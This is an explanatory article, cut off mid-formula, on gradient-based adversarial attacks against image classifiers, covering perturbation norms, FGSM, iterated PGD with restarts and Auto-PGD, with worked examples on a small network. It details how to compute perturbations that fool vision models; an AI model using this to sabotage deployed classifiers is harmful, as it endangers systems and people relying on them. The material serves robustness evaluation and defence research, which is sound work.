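# Gradient-based adversarial attacks and why they succeed where random noise fails

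## Image classifiers, perturbations and how their size is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Photographs are the best-studied case. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often switch to a wrong label, with high confidence, after an attacker adds a change too faint for people to notice. The attacker finds this change by calculating how the model's output responds to each pixel. Random noise of the same size almost never has the same effect.

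### From pixel values to a label

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of d numbers, the pixel values, and returns a list of scores, one for each class. A colour image has three values per pixel (red, green and blue). A 32×32 image from CIFAR-10, a research collection of small pictures in ten classes, has d = 3,072, and a 224×224 image from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, has d = 150,528. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1, which makes one step of brightness equal to 1/255, or about 0.004.

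The label is the class with the highest score. The scores themselves, which the literature calls logits, can be any real numbers, and a formula called the softmax converts them into probabilities. If the scores are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Suppose a three-class model gives an image of a cat the scores 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for ship. The softmax converts these to probabilities of about 0.88 for cat, 0.12 for dog and less than 0.01 for ship. The cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how wrong the model is on one image, is −log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of the true class i. Here it is about 0.13. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss over the training images small. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to make the loss large. If changing the pixels lowers the cat score to 3.9 and raises the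 dog score to 4.1, the loss rises to about 0.81 and the predicted label becomes "dog".

Somewhere between those two images, the cat and dog scores were equal. The decision boundary is the set of all inputs at which the two highest scores tie. It divides the space of possible images into regions with one label each, so changing an image's label means moving the image across the boundary. The softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the boundary is the same for scores and probabilities.

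Most of the classifiers used in experiments on adversarial attacks are convolutional networks, which pass the image through a stack of layers. A convolutional layer has a set of small filters, each of which might cover 3×3 pixels in all three colours and so have 27 weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, and at every position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. This produces a new grid of numbers, which are large where the local pattern matches the filter. Because the filter uses the same weights at every position, it can detect a vertical edge anywhere in the image, and the layer needs far fewer weights than it would if every output had its own connection to every pixel. The layer's outputs then go through a nonlinearity, most often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, the whole stack would be equivalent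 to a single linear function. Pooling then shrinks the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 block. Later layers repeat these steps on the grids from earlier layers, so a number deep in the network depends on a wide patch of the image. The last layer turns the final grids into class scores.

### Crafted perturbations and robust accuracy

A perturbation δ is a list of d numbers to add to an image x, one per pixel value. A crafted perturbation is one that an attacker has computed to make a given model err. The result, x + δ, is the adversarial example, and it must still be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label the attacker chose in advance, such as "ship". A perturbation that succeeds as a targeted attack also succeeds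 as an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the subject, Biggio and Roli (2017) call untargeted and targeted attacks "error-generic" and "error-specific", because in computer security a "targeted" attack is one aimed at particular users or samples.

Attackers can search for a perturbation in two ways. They can fix a budget ε, the largest perturbation they allow, and look for the worst error within it. Or they can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whose length is the image's distance to the boundary, r. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples ought to be minimal. A spammer with some freedom to edit a message has no reason to stop just past the boundary, where a slight adjustment of the filter would catch the message. But Biggio and Roli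 grant that the minimal perturbation is the natural quantity for someone who wants to know how sensitive a model is.

Most work on the subject assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker can read the model's weights and so compute its gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends this assumption because of Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. A model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge of it also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

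Ordinary accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may change each image within a stated budget. Computing robust accuracy exactly would require ruling out every perturbation within the budget. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, that this is intractable in general and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of images that the model still labels correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack may find errors that theirs missed, so a fragile model can seem robust if it was tested only with a weak attack.

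Random testing is no substitute for a search when the goal is to find the worst-case perturbation. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, so the system looks the same to the tester as one that never fails. Random sampling is enough to estimate an average over random perturbations, which takes a few hundred samples.

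Testing at a single budget can also mislead, because one model may be ahead of another at a small ε and behind at a larger one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε, which amounts to recording the smallest successful perturbation that any attack has found for each image. When they moved ε away from the leaderboard's reference value, nearly every defence changed rank, and 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking for perturbations of limited Euclidean length.

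### Why the true label should stay the same

All of this assumes that x + δ has the same correct label as x. If the perturbation turned a 3 into an 8, a model that classified it as an 8 would be correct. Carlini and colleagues describe the unchanged label as an assumption that motivates the definition, and this assumption needs some justification.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the clearest argument that a small enough perturbation should leave the label unchanged. An 8-bit image discards all brightness information finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond when every value changes by less than that. This argument only covers very small budgets. The usual budgets on the RobustBench leaderboard are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, which are eight and four steps of brightness, and an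 8-bit file does record differences of that size. The case for these larger budgets rests on human judgement. Croce and colleagues took budgets already established in the literature, chosen so that the true label should stay the same for every ordinary image.

What counts as a small perturbation also depends on the images. Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the brightness range, on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They justified it because each MNIST pixel records little more than ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits easily. The same budget would be obvious in a photograph.

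### Two norms and Gaussian noise

The size of a perturbation is a single number computed from its d entries, and the choice of formula matters. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length,

‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²),

and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one value,

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|.

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value at once by up to eight brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget limits the total size of the change, which the attacker may spread across many values or concentrate in one. RobustBench's ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which would allow a single value to change by half the brightness range if no others changed. Each of these budgets allows some perturbations that the other forbids.

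The longest perturbation that an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows moves all d values by ε, so its ℓ2 length is √(d·ε²) = ε√d. This is (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and (4/255) × √150,528 ≈ 6.09 for an ImageNet image. Some attacks reach this limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the simplest gradient attack, moves every value by ε except where the gradient is exactly zero.

Gaussian noise adds to each value an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Its squared length is a sum of d random terms that average σ² each, so its length is close to σ√d. The typical deviation shrinks as d grows, from about 1.3% for d = 3,072 to 0.2% for d = 150,528. When σ = ε, the noise therefore has about the same length as a full ℓ∞ perturbation, whose length is ε√d.

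| Image | Input dimension d | Budget | Greatest ℓ2 length | σ of Gaussian noise with that length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 3,072 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.031 (8 steps of brightness) |
| ImageNet, 224×224 | 150,528 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 6.09 | 0.016 (4 steps) |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 | 3,072 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 (2.3 steps) |

The ImageNet perturbation is three and a half times as long as the CIFAR-10 one, although it changes each value by half as much. ℓ2 lengths are therefore comparable between images of different sizes only after dividing by √d, which gives the typical change per value.

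Gaussian noise with the same length as a crafted perturbation can still change individual values by much more. About a third of its entries exceed σ in magnitude, and the largest of 3,072 entries is usually around 3.6σ, so noise with σ = 8/255 changes some value by nearly 30 steps and exceeds the crafted perturbation's ℓ∞ budget. If anything, this favours the noise. A comparison that matches both norms uses random signs instead, moving every value up or down by exactly ε. Uniform noise between −ε and ε stays within the ℓ∞ budget, but its length is only about 58% of ε√d, which puts the noise at a disadvantage in a test.

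These norms do not measure how different two images look to people. A photograph shifted sideways by one pixel looks the same but can be far from the original in either norm. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" as a model of real threats. They still use it because it is exact and because a model that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

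### How researchers found the examples

Biggio and Roli trace the first attacks of this kind to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen word changes would get spam past a linear filter. Many people hoped that nonlinear classifiers would be harder to fool. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013, posted online in 2017) tested that hope by descending the gradient of the classifier's output while keeping the input within a maximum distance of the original. On a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, the attack altered a "3" so that the model classified it as a "7", though it looked only weakly like one. It could change brightness by a total of 5,000 steps across 784 pixels, enough to turn nearly 20 pixels from black to white, and the researchers did not claim that the change was invisible. The attack almost always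 evaded a linear detector of malicious PDF files after adding 5 to 10 keywords. It could also evade nonlinear classifiers, although plain gradient descent often stalled on neural networks.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reached the same result with a different aim and coined the term "adversarial examples". According to Biggio and Roli, the team wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. They expected to find altered backgrounds or objects, but the changes were almost imperceptible. The paper reports the size of a change as its root mean square per pixel, which is the ℓ2 length divided by √d and so has the same unit as σ. It also compares crafted changes with Gaussian noise on handwritten digits.

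That comparison raises two questions. A crafted perturbation and a sample of noise can have exactly the same length, so both altered images are equally far from the original, yet the crafted perturbation changes the label and the noise almost never does. The difference must come from direction, so the first question is why one direction among thousands has so much effect when nearly all the others have so little. The second is why the boundary is so close in any direction at all, given that the model labels new photographs correctly and tolerates visible grain.

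## The gradient with respect to the input, and the one-step attack

An attacker who can read a model's weights can calculate the effective direction instead of searching for it. The calculation starts from the input gradient g, the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each of the d pixel values, with the weights held fixed. If the tenth entry of g is 3, raising only the tenth pixel value by a tiny amount t raises the loss by about 3t.

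### Backpropagation, one layer further

Backpropagation computes g in one forward pass and one backward pass. Measuring g by nudging each input value in turn and rerunning the model would take 150,528 extra runs for an ImageNet image. Training already uses backpropagation to find the derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and an attacker has to change very little to find them with respect to the input.

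Take a network in which layer l computes

aₗ = Wₗuₗ₋₁ + bₗ and uₗ = ReLU(aₗ).

Here u₀ is the image x, Wₗ holds the layer's weights, bₗ is a list of constants, and ReLU is the nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer, number n, has no ReLU, and its outputs are the class scores. Write J for the loss and eₗ for the derivatives of J with respect to aₗ. For a softmax followed by the cross-entropy loss, the derivatives at the scores are simply

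eₙ = p − y,

where p is the list of class probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other. In the earlier example of the cat picture, with probabilities of 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog, p − y is about −0.12 for cat and +0.12 for dog, with almost nothing for ship. The loss therefore rises equally fast whether the cat score falls or the dog score rises.

Each earlier layer's derivatives follow from those of the layer after it:

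eₗ = Wₗ₊₁ᵀeₗ₊₁, with a zero wherever aₗ was negative.

To get the derivative for a single weight, the training algorithm multiplies the entry of eₗ at the weight's output by the entry of uₗ₋₁ at its input. It has no use for derivatives with respect to the image, so it can stop at e₁. The attacker does one more multiplication:

g = W₁ᵀe₁.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on fast training against these attacks, describes this as the backpropagation gradient "extended by one layer".

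A network with three inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃),
h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃),
s = h₁ − h₂,

and let the label be A when the score s is positive and B when it is negative. At x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), h₁ is 1.0 and h₂ is 0.2, so s = 0.8 and the label is A. Both units are above zero, so the ReLUs pass everything through and the gradient of the score is

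∇s = (2, −1, 0.5) − (−1, 1, 1) = (3, −2, −0.5).

The first input affects s most because raising it raises h₁ and lowers h₂. Raising the third input raises both units, so most of its effect cancels. Training the network would instead use the derivatives of s with respect to the weights. For h₁'s three weights, these are (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), the same as the input values.

An attack uses the model's structure through the backward pass, which multiplies by every layer's weights and depends on which units were active for this particular image. In a convolutional layer, a pixel's derivative is the sum of contributions from all the filter positions that covered the pixel. A pooling step that kept the largest of four numbers sends the derivative back to that number alone. The attacker does not need to know what any filter detects.

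### The best small step under each norm

For a small perturbation δ, the first-order expansion of the loss is

J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

The attacker wants to make the sum as large as possible without exceeding the budget. The best perturbation depends on the norm that defines the budget.

An ℓ∞ budget caps each change separately, so the attacker can choose each δᵢ independently. The best choice is +ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative. Value i then contributes ε|gᵢ|, and the total gain is ε‖g‖₁, where the ℓ1 norm ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries.

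Under an ℓ2 budget, a larger change to one value leaves less for the rest. The sum Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ equals ‖g‖₂‖δ‖₂cos θ, where θ is the angle between the vectors g and δ. It is largest when θ is zero, so the best step points along the gradient and gains ε‖g‖₂.

An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes. Each unit of change to value i can add |gᵢ| to the loss, so the attacker should use the whole budget ε on the value with the largest |gᵢ|. This raises the loss by ε‖g‖∞.

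The last column below applies these results to the three-input network, where the attacker has to bring s down from 0.8 to 0.

| Norm of the budget | Best step | First-order gain in loss | Smallest step to the boundary in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ε·sign(g), every value changes by ε | ε‖g‖₁ | 0.8 / 5.5 ≈ 0.145 |
| ℓ2 | ε·g / ‖g‖₂, in proportion to the gradient | ε‖g‖₂ | 0.8 / 3.64 ≈ 0.220 |
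| ℓ1 | ±ε on one value | ε‖g‖∞ | 0.8 / 3 ≈ 0.267 |

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived all three steps from one formula for a general ℓp norm. The gain is ε times the dual norm of the gradient, ‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. (Their printed ℓ1 step omits the sign of the chosen entry, which matters when that entry is negative. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) includes it.) The same result applies to training networks. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) uses the ℓ∞ case to justify sign descent, an optimiser that moves every weight by the same amount.

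The best step is not always unique. If several gradient entries tie for the largest in magnitude, an ℓ1 attacker can split the budget among them in any way (*Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization*, 2025). Under ℓ∞, an input value whose derivative is zero can move anywhere in its allowed range without affecting the first-order gain. Attacks usually define sign(0) as 0, which leaves such values unchanged.

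For the same ℓ2 length, the signed step gains less than the step along the gradient, because it changes an input value with a derivative of 0.5 as much as one with a derivative of 3. In the example, the cosine between the signed step and the direction that lowers the score fastest is 5.5 / (√3 × 3.64) ≈ 0.87, so the signed step loses about 13% of the possible gain. If the entries of g followed a normal distribution, it would lose about 20% in high dimensions. The signed step is best only when the attacker may not change any single value by more than ε.

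### All eight signed steps in the example

Suppose the attacker of the three-input network has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.15 and wants to turn label A into label B. The loss for label A is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), which rises as s falls, so the attacker steps against ∇s = (3, −2, −0.5), lowering x₁ by 0.15 and raising x₂ and x₃ by 0.15 each. The first-order expansion predicts that s will fall by 0.15 × (3 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.825.

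The new input is (0.45, 0.55, 0.55), which gives h₁ = 0.625 and h₂ = 0.65. The score is −0.025, so the label is B. The prediction was exact because both units stayed on throughout, and the network is linear as long as no unit switches.

Moving each of the three inputs up or down by 0.15 gives eight possible perturbations, all with an ℓ∞ size of 0.15 and an ℓ2 length of about 0.26.

| Change to x₁ | Change to x₂ | Change to x₃ | Score s | Label |
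|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.025 | B |
| −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0.125 | A |
| −0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 | 0.575 | A |
| −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.725 | A |
| +0.15 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.875 | A |
| +0.15 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 1.025 | A |
| +0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 1.375 | A |
| +0.15 | −0.15 | +0.15 | 1.475 | A |

Only the step chosen using the gradient changes the label. Randomly chosen signs would produce the same step one time in eight, but far less often with thousands of inputs.

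### The fast gradient sign method

FGSM is the ℓ∞ step applied to a real model. In the notation of Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced it, the adversarial example is

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)),

where y is the true label and ∇ₓJ is the input gradient. Some values of x′ may fall below 0 or above 1, and the attacker then clips them back to the valid range. The software library that Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* offers this clipping as an option. It makes the perturbation smaller wherever a pixel is already black or white and the gradient points out of range.

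For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and lowers the loss for that label:

x′ = x − ε·sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

The minus sign is there because a low loss for t means a high probability of t. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) often set t to the class to which the model assigned the lowest probability for the image. ImageNet has many closely related classes, and a random target can produce a less interesting mistake, such as confusing one breed of dog with another, as Akhtar and Mian (2018) note in their survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*.

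Using the true label in the untargeted formula can distort an evaluation. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained on FGSM examples could classify such examples more accurately than the unaltered images. They attribute this to "label leaking", in which the network can learn to recognise the true label from the perturbation because the perturbation is a simple function of that label. They recommend using the model's predicted label for y instead.

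### The first experiments

The best-known demonstration uses a photograph that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network for ImageNet, classified as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After Goodfellow and colleagues added an FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.007, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The network classified the pattern of signs alone as a nematode with 8.2% confidence, so the gibbon classification came from adding the pattern to this photograph.

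The value 0.007 corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's conversion to real numbers. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the perturbation is too small to survive in a standard 8-bit PNG file. The attacker in this demonstration therefore had to feed the input to the network directly as numbers rather than as an altered image file.

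Goodfellow and colleagues also measured error rates over whole test sets, mostly on MNIST digits.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 3s against 7s | MNIST | 0.25 | 99% | not given |
| Softmax classifier with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
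| MP-DBM, a generative model | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| RBF network with no hidden layer | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. An RBF unit responds strongly only to inputs near one stored pattern, so the RBF network assigned low confidence to its wrong answers. The researchers took this contrast as support for their view that too much linearity makes models vulnerable.

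The logistic regression is the only model in the table for which FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation within the budget. Its score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so the first-order expansion is exact at any distance. The model's error rate on unaltered digits was 1.6%. For the deeper models, a better attack within the same budget could cause more errors than the table shows.

Most of these perturbations are much larger than the one in the panda photograph. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applies to preprocessed images whose values had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so it cannot be compared directly with the usual 8/255. The figures show that one gradient is enough to fool several kinds of model, but they provide little evidence of how small a perturbation can be. Kurakin and colleagues provide that evidence for ImageNet photographs, where FGSM produced error rates of about 63%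 to 69% for budgets between 2 and 32 steps of brightness.

The appearance of these perturbations depends on the model and the norm. The pattern that fooled the logistic regression had no recognisable connection with 3s or 7s. Lyu and colleagues took ℓ2 steps on a small neural network trained on MNIST and magnified the perturbations tenfold. Some were then easy to interpret. One erased the bottom right corner of a 2, turning it into a 7, and another extended a 3 into an 8. They explain this using the term p − y. When a model splits its probability between the correct digit and another, p − y has a large negative entry for the correct digit and a large positive one for the other digit, so the step removes strokes of the first and adds strokes of the second. This explanation assumes that each score's derivatives resemble the corresponding digit, and they showed only ten images.

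### Where a single step fails

The first-order expansion is accurate close to x, but FGSM relies on it all the way to the edge of the budget. The next term in the expansion is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Doubling ε doubles the first-order gain but multiplies this term by four. If the loss curves downwards along the step, the loss rises at first, flattens out and eventually falls, so a single full-size step can overshoot the maximum.

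Kurakin and colleagues' results contain a clear sign of this. They attacked an ordinary Inception v3, another ImageNet network, with the one-step attack towards the least likely class. Accuracy fell from 78.4% on unaltered images to 30.8% at a budget of 2 brightness steps and 27.2% at budgets of 4 and 8, but rose to 29.5% at 16. The larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller ones do, so the worst-case accuracy cannot have gone up, and the attack must have missed errors that were there. When they split the same attack into many small steps, accuracy at a budget of 16 was only 0.7%. At a budget of 2 it was 23.3%, not far below the one-step figure, as one would expect if the gradient is a good guide over short distances.

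Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, compared the perturbations themselves. On a standard Inception v3, the one-step perturbation and the iterated one had an average cosine similarity of 0.13, where 1 would mean the same direction and unrelated directions would give about 0. The single step reached about 19% of the loss that the iterated attack found. (The paper's wording is "within 19%", but it treats higher figures as better, so this has to be the fraction reached.)

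Tramèr and colleagues also improved the attack while still computing only one gradient. The attacker uses half the budget on a random signed step, computes the gradient at the new point, and uses the other half on a step in the direction of that gradient's sign. With a total budget of 16/256, this raised the error rate on Inception v3 from 69.6% to 80.0%, and on the newer Inception v4 from 60.2% to 70.5%. The random step does almost nothing by itself, so the gradient a short distance from the photograph must be a better guide than the gradient at the photograph. They conclude that the loss is generally less smooth close to the data.

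Training can make this curvature much worse. Teymourian and colleagues studied a network that had learned to resist FGSM perturbations of one fixed size and little else. Its accuracy under FGSM dropped sharply at ε = 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. They measured curvature by the cosine of the angle between the gradients at the start and end of the step. This cosine stays near 1 where the loss is almost linear, and it fell towards 0 as the network overfitted to perturbations of that one size.

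In a network built from ReLUs, the gradient of the scores changes where units switch on or off. The three-input network shows how this can make FGSM fail. At x = (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), the sum inside h₂ is −0.1, so that unit is off and contributes nothing to the gradient, which is (2, −1, 0.5). With a budget of 0.25, the signed step against the gradient leads to (0.45, 0.55, 0.05), where the score is 0.225 and the label is still A. Raising x₃ instead of lowering it would have led to (0.45, 0.55, 0.55), where the score is −0.025 and the label is B.

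There was an adversarial example within the budget, but FGSM missed it because one sign was wrong. The unit h₂ switches on after the first 0.1 of the step, and from then on the gradient is (3, −2, −0.5), which favours raising x₃. An attacker can only discover this change by stopping partway and recomputing the gradient.

FGSM can also fail when the softmax saturates. As the probability of the true class approaches 1, every entry of p − y approaches zero, and g shrinks with it. This would not matter in exact arithmetic, because the sign function discards the size of the gradient, but computers usually store these numbers with 32 bits and round them. If the cat score leads the others by 20, the probability of "cat" is within a few billionths of 1, so it rounds to 1 and the cat entry of p − y becomes exactly zero. With a lead of more than about 100, the other probabilities also round to zero.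 The computed gradient is then zero everywhere, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged.

Defensive distillation had this effect. It divides the scores by a large constant, the temperature, during training and removes the division afterwards, which leaves the trained model with very large scores. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reports that FGSM with ε = 0.3 succeeded on 88.03% of MNIST digits against an ordinary network, and on fewer than 1.5% against one distilled at a temperature of 100. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) traces the failure to gradients that had rounded to zero. The remedy is to differentiate the scores instead of the probabilities. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017), which applies the idea to image captions, gives the algebra. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own score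 is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1, while a loss built from the scores keeps a derivative of −1 with respect to the target's score until that score is the highest.

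## Attacks that take many gradient steps

An attacker who recomputes the gradient at each step can search for either the highest loss within a fixed perturbation budget or the smallest perturbation that changes the label. These two goals call for different algorithms.

### The basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the simplest search within a budget. Their basic iterative method repeats FGSM with small steps:

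1. Start from the original image, x₀ = x.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current image xₖ.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction of the gradient's sign, to xₖ + α·sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)).
4. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and within the valid brightness range. The result is xₖ₊₁.
5. Go back to line 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" set α to one brightness level and used 1.25ε or ε + 4 steps, whichever was smaller. That is 10 steps for a budget ε of 8 and 20 for a budget of 16. A pixel value needs ε steps to reach the edge of the budget, so this rule leaves a few extra steps for values that first moved in the wrong direction.

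The three-input network shows how the method recovers from a wrong sign. From x = (0.7, 0.3, 0.3), with a budget of 0.25, FGSM lowered x₃ when it should have raised it, and the label stayed at A. The basic iterative method with α = 0.125 starts in the same direction but corrects the sign after one step.

| Step | Input | Score s | Label | Signs for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.7, 0.3, 0.3) | 1.25 | A | −, +, − |
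| 1 | (0.575, 0.425, 0.175) | 0.7875 | A | −, +, + |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.55, 0.3) | 0.1 | A | −, +, + |
| 3 | (0.45, 0.55, 0.425) | 0.0375 | A | −, +, + |
| 4 | (0.45, 0.55, 0.55) | −0.025 | B | |

The unit h₂ switches on during the first step, and the new gradient then leads the attack to raise x₃. By step 2, x₁ and x₂ have reached the edge of the budget, so clipping holds them there while x₃ keeps moving.

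Kurakin and colleagues tested both attacks on Inception v3 with all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and found that the iterated attack caused more errors than FGSM for budgets below 48 brightness steps. At larger budgets the iterated attack stopped improving, while FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero at 128. They attribute this to FGSM's changes, which at that budget are large enough to make the picture unrecognisable even to people. The iterated perturbations are finer but more fragile outside the computer. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that when the researchers printed the altered images and photographed the prints, FGSM's examples remained adversarial most often and those from an iterated attack towards the least likely class did so least often.

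In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out that iterated FGSM is a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation method. PGD follows each gradient step with a projection, which moves the result to the nearest point that satisfies the constraints. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is the clipping in line 4. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length. If the total perturbation δ is then longer than ε, the attacker multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

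Their version also replaces line 1, so that the attack starts from a random point within the budget instead of the original image. An attacker can therefore run it many times and keep the best result. PGD uses randomness only at this starting point, but *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) observes that an attacker could also add a random perturbation at every iteration.

### Loss values from many random starts

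The loss of a deep network has many local maxima within the budget, and a gradient search can stop at any of them. If some were far higher than the rest, a few runs of PGD would reveal little about the worst case. To check whether any were, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

For each image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The maxima were about as far from each other as random points in the allowed region, and their directions from the original image were nearly at right angles. The loss dipped midway along the straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. Some successful perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so a first-order expansion there would have predicted a fall in the loss.

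From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher maxima of the loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist where gradient searches rarely reach them.

Restarts can help even when they reach similar loss values, because robust accuracy depends on whether the predicted label changes, and a small difference in loss can decide that. On their MNIST network, with ε = 0.3, accuracy was 93.2% after one run of 40 steps, 90.4% after twenty runs of 40 steps, and 89.3% after twenty runs of 100 steps.

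A CIFAR-10 network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) had an accuracy of 57.4% under the paper's usual attack and 57.2% under a single run of 100 steps. These similar results were not enough to show that the attack had converged, because an outside evaluator ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts and got 52.9%. The 52.9% figure comes from 1,000 test images, so its sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, too small to explain the whole gap.

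### Momentum and Auto-PGD

PGD requires the user to choose a step size. The search jumps back and forth across a maximum if the steps are too large and barely moves if they are too small. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with most fixed step sizes the loss levels off after a few iterations, so using many steps is not evidence that an attack is strong.

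Momentum reduces the jumping by carrying part of the previous move into the next one. In Croce and Hein's version, the attacker first takes an ordinary projected step from xₖ to a provisional point z, then moves to

xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + 0.75(z − xₖ) + 0.25(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)),

where P is the projection back into the budget. If two successive steps push a pixel in opposite directions, they partly cancel. Other momentum attacks keep a running total of past gradients and step along its sign.

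Auto-PGD adds a rule for choosing the step size during the search:

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, take one ordinary step, and record the image with the higher loss.
2. At each later iteration, take a step with momentum as above.
3. Whenever the new image has the highest loss so far, record it as the best.
4. At certain checkpoints, decide whether to halve the step size.
5. After a halving, return to the best image and continue from there.

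A step of 2ε can move any value from one edge of an ℓ∞ budget to the other, so the early iterations explore the whole allowed region. Later iterations refine the best point found.

Auto-PGD decides at set checkpoints whether to halve its step size. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. To stop the search from cycling, it also halves the step size if it did not do so at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. The checkpoints get closer together as the search proceeds. In a run of 100 iterations they fall at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so the attack keeps its first step size for 22 iterations and halves it if 16 or fewer of them raised the loss. The user chooses only the total number of iterations.

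Croce and Hein also replaced the loss. Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the scores, so very large scores can make its gradient round to zero, as they did under defensive distillation. Their Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss is

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

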